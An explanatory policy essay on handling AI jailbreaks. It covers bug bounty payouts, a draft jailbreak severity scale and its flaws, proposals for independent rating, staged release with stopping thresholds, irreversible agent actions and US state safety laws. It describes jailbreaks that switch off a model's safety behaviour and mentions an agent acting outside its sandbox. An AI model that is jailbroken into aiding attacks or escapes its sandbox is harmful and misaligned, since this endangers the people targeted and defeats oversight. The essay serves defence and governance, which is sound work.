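OpenAI raised its payments for software vulnerabilities in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses for good reports and regular contributors can bring the total for one finding to a maximum of $172,000.

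These payments are for faults in OpenAI's software. Finding a way to misuse a model often pays less. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased classifier, but its 2026 programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing. Yet according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has itself argued that researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate and well-paid way to report them. The open 2026 programme is better than the paid ones in most other respects, so the obvious improvement is to pay for the jailbreaks people report.

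Higher payments may not attract people who object to the conditions. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News criticized the bounty's confidentiality agreement. One was interested in the subject but wrote that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask".

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Developers and governments can also do harm by misjudging how serious a reported jailbreak is. If they ignore a serious one, criminals may use it, and if they overreact to a minor one, they may take a useful tool away from everyone, including people who defend computer systems. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to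 10.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many tries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
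| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak level 0 (informational). Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

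The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely worked. They might also do so if nobody could fix the jailbreak soon, or if it became much more dangerous when combined with another one.

Anthropic rates jailbreaks by level, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). In two of Anthropic's examples, a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is at level 4, while getting a model to reproduce a harmless database attack from common tutorials is at level 0.

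Another example shows how the date affects the rating. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines that someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could. The jailbreak would have received a high rating because the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would be rated level 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the gain would be zero.

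This makes sense for Log4Shell, which defenders have had years to repair, but it makes less sense when the baseline rises because other AI models have become more dangerous. If three companies' models can all help a criminal break into a hospital, jailbreaking a fourth company's model adds little to what the criminal can already do, but the hospital is no safer. Moonshot's standard for releasing open weights has the same weakness.

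Adding the scores can also hide a dangerous jailbreak. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first could give a single expert attacker a weapon that nobody else has, while the second is a minor nuisance. An assessor can correct this by raising the level, but the result then depends on their judgement, which the scale was supposed to make more consistent.

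A shared scale also cannot settle a dispute about facts. Anthropic would have scored the capability gain from Amazon's finding about Fable 5 at or near zero, and officials much higher, because they disagreed about what the technique could do.

### Who should own the scale?

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects to letting companies maintain a scale for their own products. A developer that boasts of withstanding attacks has a reason to rate a successful one as minor. Under the draft, a company could also keep a rating low by not disclosing the technique, since secrecy lowers the discoverability score.

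Resilient Cyber also criticizes the scale for ignoring where people use the model. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot may produce an embarrassing answer, while the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers could shut the company down. CVSS scores had a similar problem. The US government long used them to decide how quickly agencies had to repair software, although they didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could even reach it. The government has since replaced that rule with a method that considers both.

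The newsletter's author would prefer the scale to become part of a broader project at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The project's founding members include the author and people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the companies would still have some influence, but they would have to persuade people who don't work for them.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving the job to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. To judge its severity, they would consider how many subjects it works on, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain it. They would also check whether it works for a single question, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's scale does not score this separately, though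 it matters a great deal for agents.

CNAS also wants the response to a jailbreak to depend on its severity. If the jailbreak is minor, fixing it would be enough. For more serious ones, the developer might limit access to people who have proved their identity, or withdraw the model. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences, which would help even if the developer could not fix the jailbreak.

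Public officials don't profit from giving a jailbreak a low rating, but they may have political reasons to give it a high one. It may be best for a government body and an independent one to rate the same jailbreak and publish their reasons, leaving out details that an attacker could use.

So far, the companies have kept control. On 10 November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easily attackers could use them (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

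The three companies are also planning a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the US organisation through which brokers and investment firms regulate themselves. That organisation answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the AI companies want to start theirs without government oversight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Without that oversight, it would be less independent than the brokers' organisation.

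### A staged release

A developer can combine these safeguards by releasing a model in stages and requiring evidence at each one. Companies already do parts of this. Anthropic tested its unreleased classifier with invited researchers until 18 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, which left little time to fix anything found at the end. In 2026 the company also promised the government earlier access to models with much stronger abilities, as Quartz (2026) reported.

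The table sets out one possible sequence.

| Stage | Who takes part | Evidence needed to move on | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Staff, AI attackers and invited experts | Experts who have worked for weeks know of no unrepaired way to cause serious harm, and staff have measured the agent's abilities with its safeguards off | Not applicable, since the agent stays at this stage until it passes |
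| Public contest | Anyone, in a sandbox | Contestants find a weakness that the organisers planted in a comparison system, and new kinds of attack have become rare | Someone finds a critical jailbreak, or the agent acts outside the sandbox |
| Vetted users | Known people and organisations, with limits on what the agent can do | Monitored use supports the agreed failure rate, and staff have practised restoring the old version | Failures exceed the agreed rate, or nobody can explain a serious one |
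| Public | One per cent of users, then more | The failure rate holds at each increase | The same conditions, or the monitoring stops working |

Before it sees the results, the developer should set numerical thresholds for stopping and name the person who decides. Otherwise, a team that has already announced a launch date can easily find a reason to continue. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

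One possible threshold for releasing a model to the public is the cost of breaking its safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. A rule that no universal jailbreak may cost less than $1,000 would have kept both models out of public use until their developers had improved them. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard of defences that other developers already use, which makes it hard for a company to argue that they are impractical.

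The vetted stage can produce useful evidence about ordinary failures if the monitoring is good. If 10,000 people use an agent five times a day for 30 days, they will use it 1.5 million times in total. A harmful failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would happen about 15 times. But if users report only one failure in 100, the developer has a 14 per cent chance of hearing about any of them, so it would probably move on to a wider release believing the agent was safe.

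Staged release disadvantages people who have to wait for access. A hospital that is not on the list of vetted users may need help finding flaws in its software as urgently as a large technology company does. Developers can reduce this unfairness by publishing the conditions for joining and by accepting small organisations that meet them.

### An agent whose actions cannot be undone

The conditions for withdrawing an agent protect future users, but they don't help anyone the agent has already harmed. If an agent causes someone to take a fatal dose of medicine, the developer can't undo that harm, even by withdrawing the agent within an hour.

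Developers can sometimes make an action reversible. If an agent pays bills, for example, they could hold each payment for a day and limit the total. Most mistakes would then cost little, and the stages would work as intended.

An agent that controls a drug pump in intensive care is harder to test, because patients may need a change of dose immediately. The hospital could first have the agent recommend doses while a doctor still decides. Staff could compare thousands of recommendations with the doctors' choices without putting any patient at risk. By the 3/n rule, though, they would need about three million recommendations without a dangerous error to support the claim that such errors occur less than once in a million recommendations.

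Even this would not fully reproduce the agent's real work. When a doctor overrules the agent's bad dose recommendation, the patient's later condition depends on the doctor's dose, so nobody learns how the agent would have handled the results of its own mistake. A simulation could show this, but only as accurately as it represents patients. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce military systems, advanced laboratories or real crises either.

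At some point the agent has to give its first dose without a doctor's approval. The hospital can make that step less dangerous by starting with a drug that is hard to overdose on and capping the pump's dose at a limit the agent can't change. If an action can't be limited this way, the first failure may be the catastrophe the test was meant to prevent.

### What the law requires

Three US states have made some of these precautions compulsory for large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of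 such a developer's annual revenue.

Both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the example launch at the start of this section, the developer would have fixed the fault 11 days before California's ordinary deadline.

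The developer might not have had to report the fault. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. These include a loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Two thousand cases of bad medical advice could fall outside this definition, and so could a universal jailbreak that nobody had yet used to hurt anyone. A developer may therefore be able to keep some of the most useful findings from public testing to itself.

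SB 53 also does not require developers to let the public test their models, and its whistleblower protections cover employees but not outside researchers. Someone outside the company who finds a jailbreak still depends on the developer's promise not to sue.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can compare a developer's records with its framework if the framework states the failure rate above which the developer will withdraw an agent, but will have very little to check if the framework only promises to act responsibly.
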